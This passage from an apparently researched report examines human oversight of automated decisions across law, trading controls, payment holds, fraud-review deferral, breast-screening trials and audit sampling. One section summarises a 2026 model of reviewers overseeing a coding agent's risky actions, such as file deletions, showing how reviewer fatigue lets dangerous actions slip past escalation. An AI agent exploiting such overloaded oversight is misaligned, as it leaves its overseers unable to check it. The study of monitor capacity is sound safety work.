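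The directive also requires platforms to supervise their automated systems, evaluate their effects on workers at least every two years, and have enough staff for both tasks. Those staff must have the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. This comes closer to regulating workload than the AI Act does, but the directive doesn't specify how many staff are "sufficient". The two-week deadline limits how long a worker waits but doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing the case.

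The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts by software alone. A user then has at least six months to complain, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Supervision is a weaker requirement than having a person decide each complaint. In the earlier example of a million removed posts, this duty would apply to fewer than 1.5% of the removals.

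Britain has moved towards human review on request for most decisions. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts. The Act also relaxes the old prohibition, which now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. For other significant decisions, an organisation may let software decide if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask.

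California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, targets employers who rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers.

The table compares the European and British rules.

| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | While the system runs | When someone asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person decides, unless an exception applies | No specific duty | Human intervention where an exception applies |
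| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people confirm remote biometric matches, with exceptions | People can monitor, override and stop the system | No duty in this article |
| Platform Work Directive | A person decides on suspension or termination | Staff supervise and evaluate the system | The platform reviews the decision and replies within two weeks |
| Digital Services Act | Software may decide | No duty to supervise each removal | Staff supervise the decision on the complaint |
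| UK Act of 2025 | Software may decide most cases | No specific duty | Human intervention |

None of these laws limits caseloads or sets a minimum time per case, understandably, because they cover such different decisions. Employers, who pay for reviewers' time, therefore decide how much attention each case gets, and courts may judge years later whether it was enough.

Approval beforehand protects people who would never complain, but it is possible only if the decision can wait, and staff must check every decision, including the many that are obviously right. Review on request needs far fewer staff and can give each case more time, but it depends on people knowing their rights. PPC Land cites research by the Dutch authority which found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. Supervision while the system runs can catch a fault that affects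 thousands of people at once, but it is unlikely to find the one driver whose passengers confused him with somebody else.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who carried out the risk-score experiments with Chen, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency criticised for using an inaccurate algorithm can answer that a person always has the final say, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.

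Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Without evidence that its staff could catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not cite their presence as a reason to adopt it.

The experiments on automation bias support the first part of Green's argument well. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the oversight rules. Some might have dropped a controversial system, and others might have used it with no human involved. A survey of policies cannot show which would have been more common.

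In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. The blame usually falls on the person nearest to the accident, who may have had little control over it.

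One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators, who had misunderstood the state of the reactor. But an indicator light had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. She makes a similar argument about the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to deal with unreliable speed readings.

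A law that requires a company to name an overseer, but doesn't ensure that the overseer has enough time, could put more people in this position. Sterz and colleagues would not hold them responsible, but an employer looking for someone to blame might. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports a warning from Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that reviewers can be blamed for harm caused by poor design or by the choice to use an algorithm at all, which makes human review a "band-aid" on a broken process.

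The law can reduce this risk. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers who use their authority, and the Dutch draft says employers should check reviewers' work but not punish them for a mistake. Regulators can also look beyond the person closest to the mistake, as British regulators did when they fined Citigroup for its weak controls.

### What review offers besides catching errors

The main reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason for human review. Someone who loses a job or a loan may reasonably want to give their account to a person who can understand it and has to answer it. Article 22 reflects this by giving people the right to express their point of view as well as to contest the decision. A driver can say that he took a long detour because the police had closed a bridge, which Uber's software may have had no way to detect.

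Requiring reviewers to give reasons also makes the organisation easier to hold to account, because a court can test those reasons. And one complaint can reveal a fault in the rule. If the closed bridge affected 300 drivers and only one appealed, a reviewer who reported the pattern could clear all 300, though only one would appear in a count of overturned appeals.

This reply works only if the reviewer has time to listen and power to change the result. Wagner studied content moderators at a large social network who typically had a few seconds for each item. In a passage that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, he concluded that they seemed to be involved partly to suggest human agency "when there is actually very little". Green's criticism best fits this kind of review, which provides no hearing and little protection from errors.

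When reviewers have time and power, Green's argument and the reply are compatible. A wrongly suspended driver is better off with a proper hearing whether or not Uber should automate suspensions. But the hearing comes after he has lost income, and offering it does not show that the software was accurate enough to suspend him.

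## Automatic limits, stops and delays

An appeal may restore one driver's account, but it comes too late to stop software that is suspending hundreds of people an hour. A second program can act in time by rejecting an order, halting a market or holding a payment when a value crosses a limit that people set in advance.

### Checking an order before it leaves

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one. These brokers must have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. The rule is also meant to protect other firms and the stability of the financial system, according to *Market Access*, a page by FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers.

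Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker's software must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the price or size looks like a mistake, or if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The SEC lets the broker set these limits. For example, if a broker chose to reject any offer to buy at more than 1% above the last price, its software would block a customer's order for 20,000 shares at $51 when the last price was $50.

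| Check | Broker's limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the last price | 2% above it | Pass |
| Size | 50,000 shares | 20,000 shares | Pass |
| Value | $2 million | $1.02 million | Pass |
| Customer's total credit | $10 million | $9.4 million in use, $10.42 million with this order | Reject |

The broker rejects the order because of what the customer has already bought or ordered, even if the order is fine by itself, so the software has to count each order the moment it goes out. If a runaway program sends thousands of small orders, each one will pass the first three checks, and only a running total will stop the program.

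A limit does little if the person it restrains can raise it. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports that a broker may hand control of certain regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, brokers must also test their controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies the controls each year based on those tests. These requirements were already law when Knight Capital ran its router with an account limit that could not stop an order.

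The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. It also requires a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated employee switches it on again.

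Sometimes a firm has a good reason to send an order that its own software has blocked. RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it. At Citigroup, a trader acting alone could dismiss hundreds of softer warnings with a click.

Firms must also have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their orders that have not yet traded. To use it selectively, a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order. The function stops a position from growing but does not close it. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned all the shares it had bought by mistake and would have had to sell them. The European Commission separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market. This is harder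 because other firms may be relying on its orders.

RTS 6 also requires people to watch all algorithmic trading in real time, to catch problems that get past the limits. The trader in charge must do this, and so must a risk function that does not report to that trader. Their software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second, so an alert could have met the deadline and still come after 7,500 trades, and someone would then have had to read it. Although five seconds is short by human standards, a machine can trade so much in that time that the automatic limits have to catch most problems.

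Exchanges have their own controls in case a member's controls fail. The EU's companion standard, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to be able to cancel a member's orders. An exchange can also see when many firms are selling at once, which no single member can see.

### Halting a market

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges use one for the whole share market, based on the fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous day's close.

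| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The thresholds were higher in 2010, and the Flash Crash did not reach them. The crash also showed that single shares can go wrong while the index falls less, so the exchanges added a price band for each share, outside which no trade may take place. For most large companies the band runs 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and for most smaller ones 10%. If buyers or sellers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Such bands would have prevented the trades at a penny, but the pauses can make a fund hard to price when many of the shares it holds have stopped trading. On 24 August 2015, American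 exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds.

A trading halt gives people time to find out what is happening and lets buyers who were not watching arrive. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. For example, a fund may have to raise cash on a day when the index has fallen 6.5% and trading halts at 7%. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell for a while and may get a worse price afterwards, so it sells now. Others do the same, and together they push the index to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show mathematically how it can arise even among rational investors. In their model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

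The best-known example is the circuit breaker that China introduced on 4 January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of trading, and said that a magnet effect had contributed to the falls.

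The speed of the second fall on 7 January fits that explanation well. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had to hurry once trading resumed. But investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares also kept falling in the following weeks, without the breaker. The breaker probably made those two days worse but did not cause the slump.

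The American circuit breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each halt came after the index had fallen 7%, and the index did not reach a 13% fall on any of the four days. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the group included the organisations that run the breaker, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. The four days are also a weak test of the magnet effect, because the index approached the threshold slowly only on 18 March. Trading halted within minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, and about a second after it on 16 March, which left no time for a rush to sell.

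Studies of single shares cover more events, but their results conflict. In Taiwan, where a share's price could move only 7% in a day, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, a pattern known as the magnet effect. They found only weak evidence of it near the lower limit, where frightened sellers should matter most. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction instead of stopping trade. The difference makes sense if traders fear being locked in. That fear would also explain why China did worse than the United States, since China's second halt was close to its first and lasted the rest of the day.

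All these studies have to distinguish a rush to trade before the halt from ordinary momentum, because a price that has just fallen 6% is often falling fast anyway. One remedy for the rush is to keep the thresholds secret, so that traders don't know when a halt is near. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to publish their arrangements for handling volatility but lets them keep the exact parameters secret. Traders may still estimate the limits from past halts, and an investor caught by a secret limit has had no chance to plan for it.

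### Holding a suspicious payment

Market halts last minutes because thousands of people need to trade, but a bank can hold a single suspicious payment for much longer. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline, the end of the next business day, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and explain why, unless that would be unlawful, and must cover any resulting interest or charges.

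The EU's pending Payment Services Regulation would give banks less time than British rules do. Under the agreed text published by the European Parliament (2026), a bank that has suspended an ordinary transfer must make all reasonable efforts to reach the payer and decide by the end of the next business day. The payer must be able to reach the bank at any hour. If a payment is ordered on a Friday, the bank would normally have until Monday, whereas a British bank could have until Thursday.

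A bank cannot hold an instant euro transfer, because it must accept or refuse it within ten seconds. It could refuse the €900 transfer and suggest an ordinary one, which it can suspend while someone calls the woman in Munich. The British rule allows holds even on domestic transfers that normally arrive within seconds.

The recipient's bank is the last one able to stop the money. According to a note from the Council of the EU, letting it freeze suspicious funds had broad support during the negotiations, although some governments thought two days might not be adequate. Under the agreed text, the bank may instead send the money back if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and must do so if the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". With an instant transfer, it too must answer within the ten seconds.

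Holding a payment gives an analyst time to call the customer, but the call may not help because fraudsters often coach their victims to reassure the bank. Even then, a day's delay gives the victim time to talk to a friend or notice that the fraudster has become impatient. The delay matters most for scams that leave the customer without a refund. The Paypers notes that the new right to a refund for bank impersonation does not cover investment or romance scams.

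Holding payments does not, however, give the bank more analysts. The 200 analysts in the earlier example had 1,200 hours a day between them. If each held payment needs a 15-minute telephone call instead of a five-minute review, they can deal with 4,800 a day. Only the strictest threshold in the earlier table, which flags 3,999 payments, stays within that limit. At the setting that flags 53,975, more than 49,000 held payments would join the backlog every day, and when the holds expired the bank would have to decide on them without having spoken to anyone. A longer hold helps with a temporary rise in flagged payments, but not with a permanent shortage of staff.

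At the strictest threshold, half of the held payments are legitimate. That is about 2,000 a day, or 730,000 a year, and one in every 5,000 legitimate payments. Most of the affected customers will face a day's delay and some frustration, but someone whose deposit on a flat arrives late may lose the flat, and reimbursing interest and charges will not make up for that.

The European Parliament text gives banks a reason to hold too many payments. A bank that has good reason to suspect fraud and still sends the money bears the loss, unless the payer took part in the fraud, and the bank must prove that it did not break the rule. If it wrongly holds a payment, it only has to make a telephone call and deal with an annoyed customer. Under the text, neither an unusual payment nor a mismatch between the recipient's name and the account is enough by itself to justify suspicion. The bank also may not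 charge a fee for refusing a payment over suspected fraud.

### Releasing software in stages

The failures at Knight and Cloudflare both began with a change by the company's own staff. Engineers can contain such a fault by limiting what a new version can do at first.

They may begin by running the new model silently beside the old one, which is called shadow deployment. Both models score every live payment, but only the old one's score has any effect. Engineers record the new scores and compare them with the old. This would have revealed the 12% jump in alerts that Abolfadl found after converting a model to another file format, before any analyst had to deal with it. Shadow deployment cannot show how people will react to the new model's decisions, because honest customers and fraudsters never experience its refusals and so don't complain or change tactics in response.

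The next step is to let the new model decide a small share of real cases, which engineers call a canary release. Suppose the bank with 10 million payments a day gives the new model 1% of its accounts. If the new model behaves like the old one, it will raise about 540 alerts a day, or 22 an hour. Chance alone will move the hourly figure by about five either way. The bank could set its software to restore the old model if alerts exceed 45 in an hour, after allowing for busy and quiet times of day. A fault that tripled the alerts would trigger this rule in less than an hour and affect one customer in a hundred.

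The same rule would miss a model that had become worse at finding fraud. About 50 frauds a day would occur on the test accounts, of which the old model would flag 40. If the new one flagged only 30, the daily total would fall from 540 alerts to 530, well within normal variation. The bank would find out days or months later, when customers reported the missed frauds. Automatic rollback therefore works best against crashes, delays and sudden surges in alerts, which the bank can measure immediately.

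Restoring the last good version also takes preparation. Knight's staff made the losses worse by going back to code that still contained the old fault. A rollback has to restore code, settings and data files together, and engineers need to test it beforehand. It does not reverse decisions the faulty version has already made.

Staging also delays updates. If Cloudflare had tried each feature file on a few machines for ten minutes, the rest of the network would have faced new attacks with old information during that time. But the trial would have had a good chance of confining the November 2025 crash to those few machines.

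### A cap on account suspensions

A limit can apply to decisions about people as well as to orders and payments. Suppose an online marketplace uses software to suspend sellers suspected of fraud. The software normally suspends about 40 sellers an hour, and the company caps suspensions at 80 in any 60 minutes. Then a faulty update makes it suspend 30 sellers a minute.

The previous hour's total is already 40, so the software reaches the cap about 80 seconds later. From then on it continues to score sellers but queues each proposed suspension instead of carrying it out, and it calls the employee on duty. Her screen shows the number of suspensions, the reason the software gives most often, the time of the last update and ten cases from the queue. She only has to see that these are ordinary sellers, without finding the fault, and this may take her a few minutes once she is at her desk.

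If she needs 20 minutes in all, 600 proposed suspensions will be in the queue. She cancels them and restores the 40 sellers who lost their accounts before the freeze. Without the cap, all 640 would have been locked out, even if somebody had noticed as quickly.

The company must ensure the software cannot restart itself. If it resumed as soon as the hourly count fell below 80, it could suspend up to 1,920 sellers a day without exceeding the cap. The throttle in RTS 6 deals with the same problem by requiring a designated person to switch the system back on.

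Choosing the cap means weighing false stops against late ones. If suspensions occur independently, a cap of 45 would be exceeded by chance in about one hour in five, and the employee would soon learn to press "resume" without looking. A cap of 80 would almost never be exceeded by chance, but a wave of real fraud could exceed it. The 600 sellers in the queue would then be criminals who could keep trading for another 20 minutes. If each took €50 from customers in that time, the freeze would cost €30,000. The people responsible for fraud losses will want a higher cap and those responsible for wrongful suspensions a lower one, so neither group should set it alone.

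### Letting cases through or blocking them

The frozen marketplace leaves sellers' accounts open while it waits for a person, which engineers call failing open. A system that fails closed blocks everything until someone repairs it. Designers have to choose between the two beforehand, because software that stops will do one or the other even if nobody planned for it. During Cloudflare's outage, customers on the newer software saw error pages, while the older software treated every visitor as a bot.

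When a bank's fraud model fails, letting most payments through does less harm than blocking them all. In an hour, about 417,000 payments arrive, of which 208 are fraudulent, and the model would have flagged 167 of those. Failing closed, which means blocking every payment, would stop them but would also stop about 416,000 honest payments, including those of people at a petrol pump with no other card.

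That calculation assumes that fraudsters do not know about the failure. If they do, they will send as many payments as they can, and an attacker who knows that the bank fails open has a reason to cause the failure. A default that varies by payment would be better. The bank could let through small payments and payments to familiar recipients, and hold large payments to new recipients until the model is working again. Such simple rules need little data and can run on separate equipment. Under the pending EU regulation, banks would be liable for payments they fail to monitor, so a bank that chose to fail open would bear the resulting losses.

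Automatic stops in trading usually block new orders. This prevents new orders from adding to a mistaken position, but it leaves a firm exposed if it was about to hedge a risk. The firm should still be able to cancel existing orders during the block, or it will be stuck with trades it no longer wants.

The choice of default is hardest where stopping and continuing can both do serious harm. A hospital cannot let a ventilator stop just because its software has detected an inconsistency, but it cannot let the machine keep pumping at an unsafe pressure either. Engineers need a third state that is tolerable until a person arrives, such as a fixed, moderate setting with a loud alarm.

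### Errors that stay below the limit

Suppose the marketplace's software wrongly suspends one seller an hour in addition to the usual 40. That adds up to 8,760 sellers a year, far more than the faulty update would have reached before somebody stopped it. But the hourly count normally varies by about six either way, so a rise from 40 to 41 would go unnoticed, and the cap of 80 would never take effect.

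Counting over a longer period helps a little. In a 30-day month the company would expect 28,800 suspensions and see 29,520, more than chance would explain. But the amount of real fraud could easily change by 2.5% from one month to the next. If the software was already making the mistake when the company set its cap, the 40 suspensions that everyone regards as normal would include the mistaken ones.

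Totals can also hide a concentrated error. If the software suspended every seller from one small town, the national count would hardly move. Separate caps by region or type of seller would catch this, but only for groups that somebody thought of in advance, and each extra cap adds false stops.

Some people stay below a limit on purpose. A fraudster who learns that a bank holds transfers above €1,000 will ask for €900, then ask again the next day. The bank can make this harder by keeping the limit secret and changing it often, but this leaves honest customers unsure why the bank held their payment.

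Price bands, order caps and suspension counts measure how much a system is doing or how fast, not whether a particular decision was right. To find a single wrongful suspension when activity is normal, someone has to check a sample of ordinary cases.

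## Using limited human attention well

The 200 analysts in the earlier example can review 14,400 cases a day at five minutes per case, while the bank's software decides 10 million. How much they achieve depends partly on which cases reach them. Under a rule that researchers call deferral, software passes selected cases to a person instead of deciding them itself.

### Choosing which cases people see

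The simplest rule is to send people the cases the model is least certain about. In fraud detection, the software acts when the model puts the chance of fraud near 0% or 100%, and a person decides when the chance is near 50%, because the model is most likely to be wrong there. But this rule ignores how serious a mistake would be and whether the person would do any better than the model.

Deferral by expected cost accounts for both the chance of an error and its cost. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, M the cost of letting a fraud through and R the cost of refusing an honest payment. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × M, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. If the software decides, it picks the option with the lower expected cost. The payment goes to an analyst only if the cost of the analyst's time plus the expected cost of the analyst's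 mistakes is lower still.

The table compares two ordinary transfers that a bank could hold. The figures are invented and are based on an analyst who is wrong one time in ten and a five-minute review that costs €3.33.

| | Small transfer (€20) | Large transfer (€9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud | 50% | 4% |
| Cost of refusing it if honest | €30 | €300 |
| Expected cost of sending it | €10 | €360 |
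| Expected cost of refusing it | €15 | €288 |
| Expected cost of a review | €6 | €68 |
| Saving from a review | €4 | €220 |

A bank that sent its analyst the cases its model was least sure about would send the €20 transfer, even though five minutes on the other transfer would save about fifty times as much. But calculating these savings requires trustworthy probabilities. If drift has lowered the real chance of fraud to 1% while the model still estimates 4%, the bank's analysts will spend time on the wrong transfers.

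Analysts also differ in skill, and none of them can take every case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) propose a method for assigning fraud alerts that accounts for both. One model estimates the chance that an alert is fraud. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given alert. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per case. A solver then looks for the best way to assign a batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, without exceeding any analyst's workload limit, since otherwise the strongest analyst could end up with every alert.

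Most of the team work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They tested the method on artificial bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, and report that errors cost 8.4% less on average. In one of the six scenarios, the method's advantage over assigning alerts at random could have been due to chance. Where false alarms cost the least, the second model could not predict which alerts the analysts would get right.

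These tests used simulated analysts, not people. The analysts made errors according to a formula, and Alves and colleagues designed them to do better on average than rejecting every flagged application. The result shows that the method can exploit predictable differences between analysts, if real analysts have them.

The method could also be unfair to staff. If it sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, which may look bad at their next appraisal. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's performance has changed.

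### Simulated reviewers who tire

Alves and colleagues assume that an analyst performs as well on the last case of the day as on the first. Two papers from 2026 drop this assumption, but they too use equations in place of real human reviewers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, considers 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files. Software scores the risk of each action and either allows it or escalates it to a person. The modelled reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable. At review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

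r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

If C is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied how many actions the software escalated.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the software escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
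| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation because routine requests tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, escalating everything would be safest. So 64% is not a target for real systems. A lot of danger still gets through at that setting, partly because the software scored these deliberately hard cases poorly.

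Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument, reasoning that a bank eventually learns which cases were fraud and can use them to measure how well its analysts and its model perform. This is too optimistic about refused payments, which never receive a reliable label.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns by trial and error when to defer a case to a human reviewer, taking into account the reviewer's tiredness as a session goes on. The simulated reviewer used in training improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Only deferred cases add to the fatigue. For each decision, the software receives the current case and the number it has already deferred. On four image collections, including slides of colon tissue, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of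 automation tested.

However, the simulation assumes a steep decline. In one test, the reviewer's accuracy peaks at 80% to 100% and can fall to between 40% and 50% within a session of 200 images. The English mammogram readers described earlier showed no measurable fall in cancer detection over the same number of cases. The simulation also assumes that reviewers don't recover within a session, although a half-hour break helped Mackworth's observers. A bank would have to measure how its own analysts tire before relying on either model.

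### A randomised test in breast screening

Much stronger evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which real radiologists divided their attention according to a machine's estimate of risk. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

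In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or above. Radiologists were instructed to display these marks only after reading the images themselves, and to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which received the standard reading instead.

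| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The last row is therefore important because it counts interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that radiologists missed.

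Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly achieved its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The proportion of cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%.

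For a bank, the trial shows that reducing human work need not reduce accuracy if the cuts fall on low-risk cases. But at least one human still read every mammogram, so the trial tested removing second opinions, not leaving decisions to software. It also combined risk-based allocation with marks on the images, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the extra cancers detected. The workload figure is a count of readings, not minutes, and a radiologist who knows that nobody else will look may take longer.

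Screening is also easier to supervise than payments. A mammogram can wait days to be read, biopsies and cancer registers later reveal many mistakes, and tumours do not change in response to the scoring, as fraudsters do. Most of the 16 radiologists also had long experience, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

### Auditing a random sample

Whatever method a bank uses to choose cases by risk, no analyst will see a type of payment that the model is confidently wrong about. The bank can discover such errors by having people check randomly chosen decisions, including decisions to let payments through.

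Suppose that a share p of all decisions is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, the bank needs to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

The required sample size, n, is about 3/p, where p is the share of decisions that are wrong. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, n is about 3,000. That is enough whether the bank makes one million decisions or a billion, as long as the sample is random and small compared with the total. At five minutes per case, the audit takes 250 hours.

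The formula assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only 70% of errors, detectable errors make up 0.07% of decisions, and the required sample rises to about 4,280. The low-prevalence effect may well lower the detection rate in an audit, where nearly every decision is right. Auditors may also follow the original decision if they see it before making their own.

If auditors who catch every error find none in a sample of 3,000 decisions, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its decisions is wrong. Measuring the error rate takes a much larger sample. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth either way, the bank would need to find about 100 errors, which means reading about 100,000 decisions.

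Random samples also miss harm to small groups. Suppose one customer in 200 has recently moved to the country, and the bank's software gets 10% of its decisions about them wrong because their accounts have little history. If these customers make payments as often as everyone else, these errors make up one decision in 2,000. A random sample of 3,000 decisions would include about 15 about these customers, with a 22% chance that none was wrong. Auditors who found one or two mistakes would still have little reason to connect them.

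If the auditors instead drew a separate sample from this group, by the same formula they would have a 95% chance of finding an error after reviewing 29 decisions, which would take less than two and a half hours. But the bank has to know who belongs to the group, and it may have no lawful or reliable record of characteristics such as ethnicity. It also has to think of checking that group, and complaints and unusual clusters of refusals can help it do so.

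### Planted cases and tolerable alarm rates

Airports can use a technique called threat image projection to measure how many threats their screeners miss. The x-ray machine inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the image or lets the bag through, the machine displays a message showing that it was a test and whether the screener caught it. This also gives screeners practice and feedback on threats they might otherwise never see.

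Threat image projection also produces a catch rate, but a single screener's rate is unreliable unless it is based on many images. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling results over enough tests and drawing the images from a large, representative library. They also warned that some images are much harder than others, partly because of the angle of the object and what else is in the bag.

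A bank could do the same with invented frauds. If 1% of the 14,400 daily reviews were planted frauds, the team would see 144 a day and spend 12 analyst hours on them. Within a month the bank would know the team's catch rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. An individual analyst would need three and a half months to see 50 planted frauds, and a score of 80% on those could easily be 11 points too high or too low, so the bank should be slow to judge individuals by their scores.

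Planted cases make real ones seem less rare, which may help people find them. But the study of probe trials mentioned earlier found that the benefit was mainly for targets like the planted ones. If the bank plants only last year's scams, its analysts may improve mainly at spotting those. Planted cases also have to look real, and the software must prevent any money from moving when an analyst approves one.

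Practice cannot make up for more alarms than a person can handle. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, one every two or three seconds. The priorities assigned to the alarms did little to help the operators tell which ones mattered.

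The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, in 1999. Its benchmarks include the average number of alarms per operator during normal running.

| Average rate | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
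| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

Under the guidance, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset is manageable, and more than 100 is excessive. These benchmarks are based largely on industrial experience, so they are better used as warning signs than as exact limits. They also apply only to alarms that each need a response. The American supercomputing centre's 14,000 daily alerts, about ten a minute for the whole team, were far too many for people to respond to each one.

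A bank can use such a benchmark as a design limit. If a new rule would push an analyst's alerts above the agreed rate, the rule's author has to remove or combine other rules first. This makes the burden of a weak rule visible before it falls on analysts.

### Telling whether a review is real

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is the most direct measure of whether they are doing their job. Two other measures take less work because software already records the necessary data.

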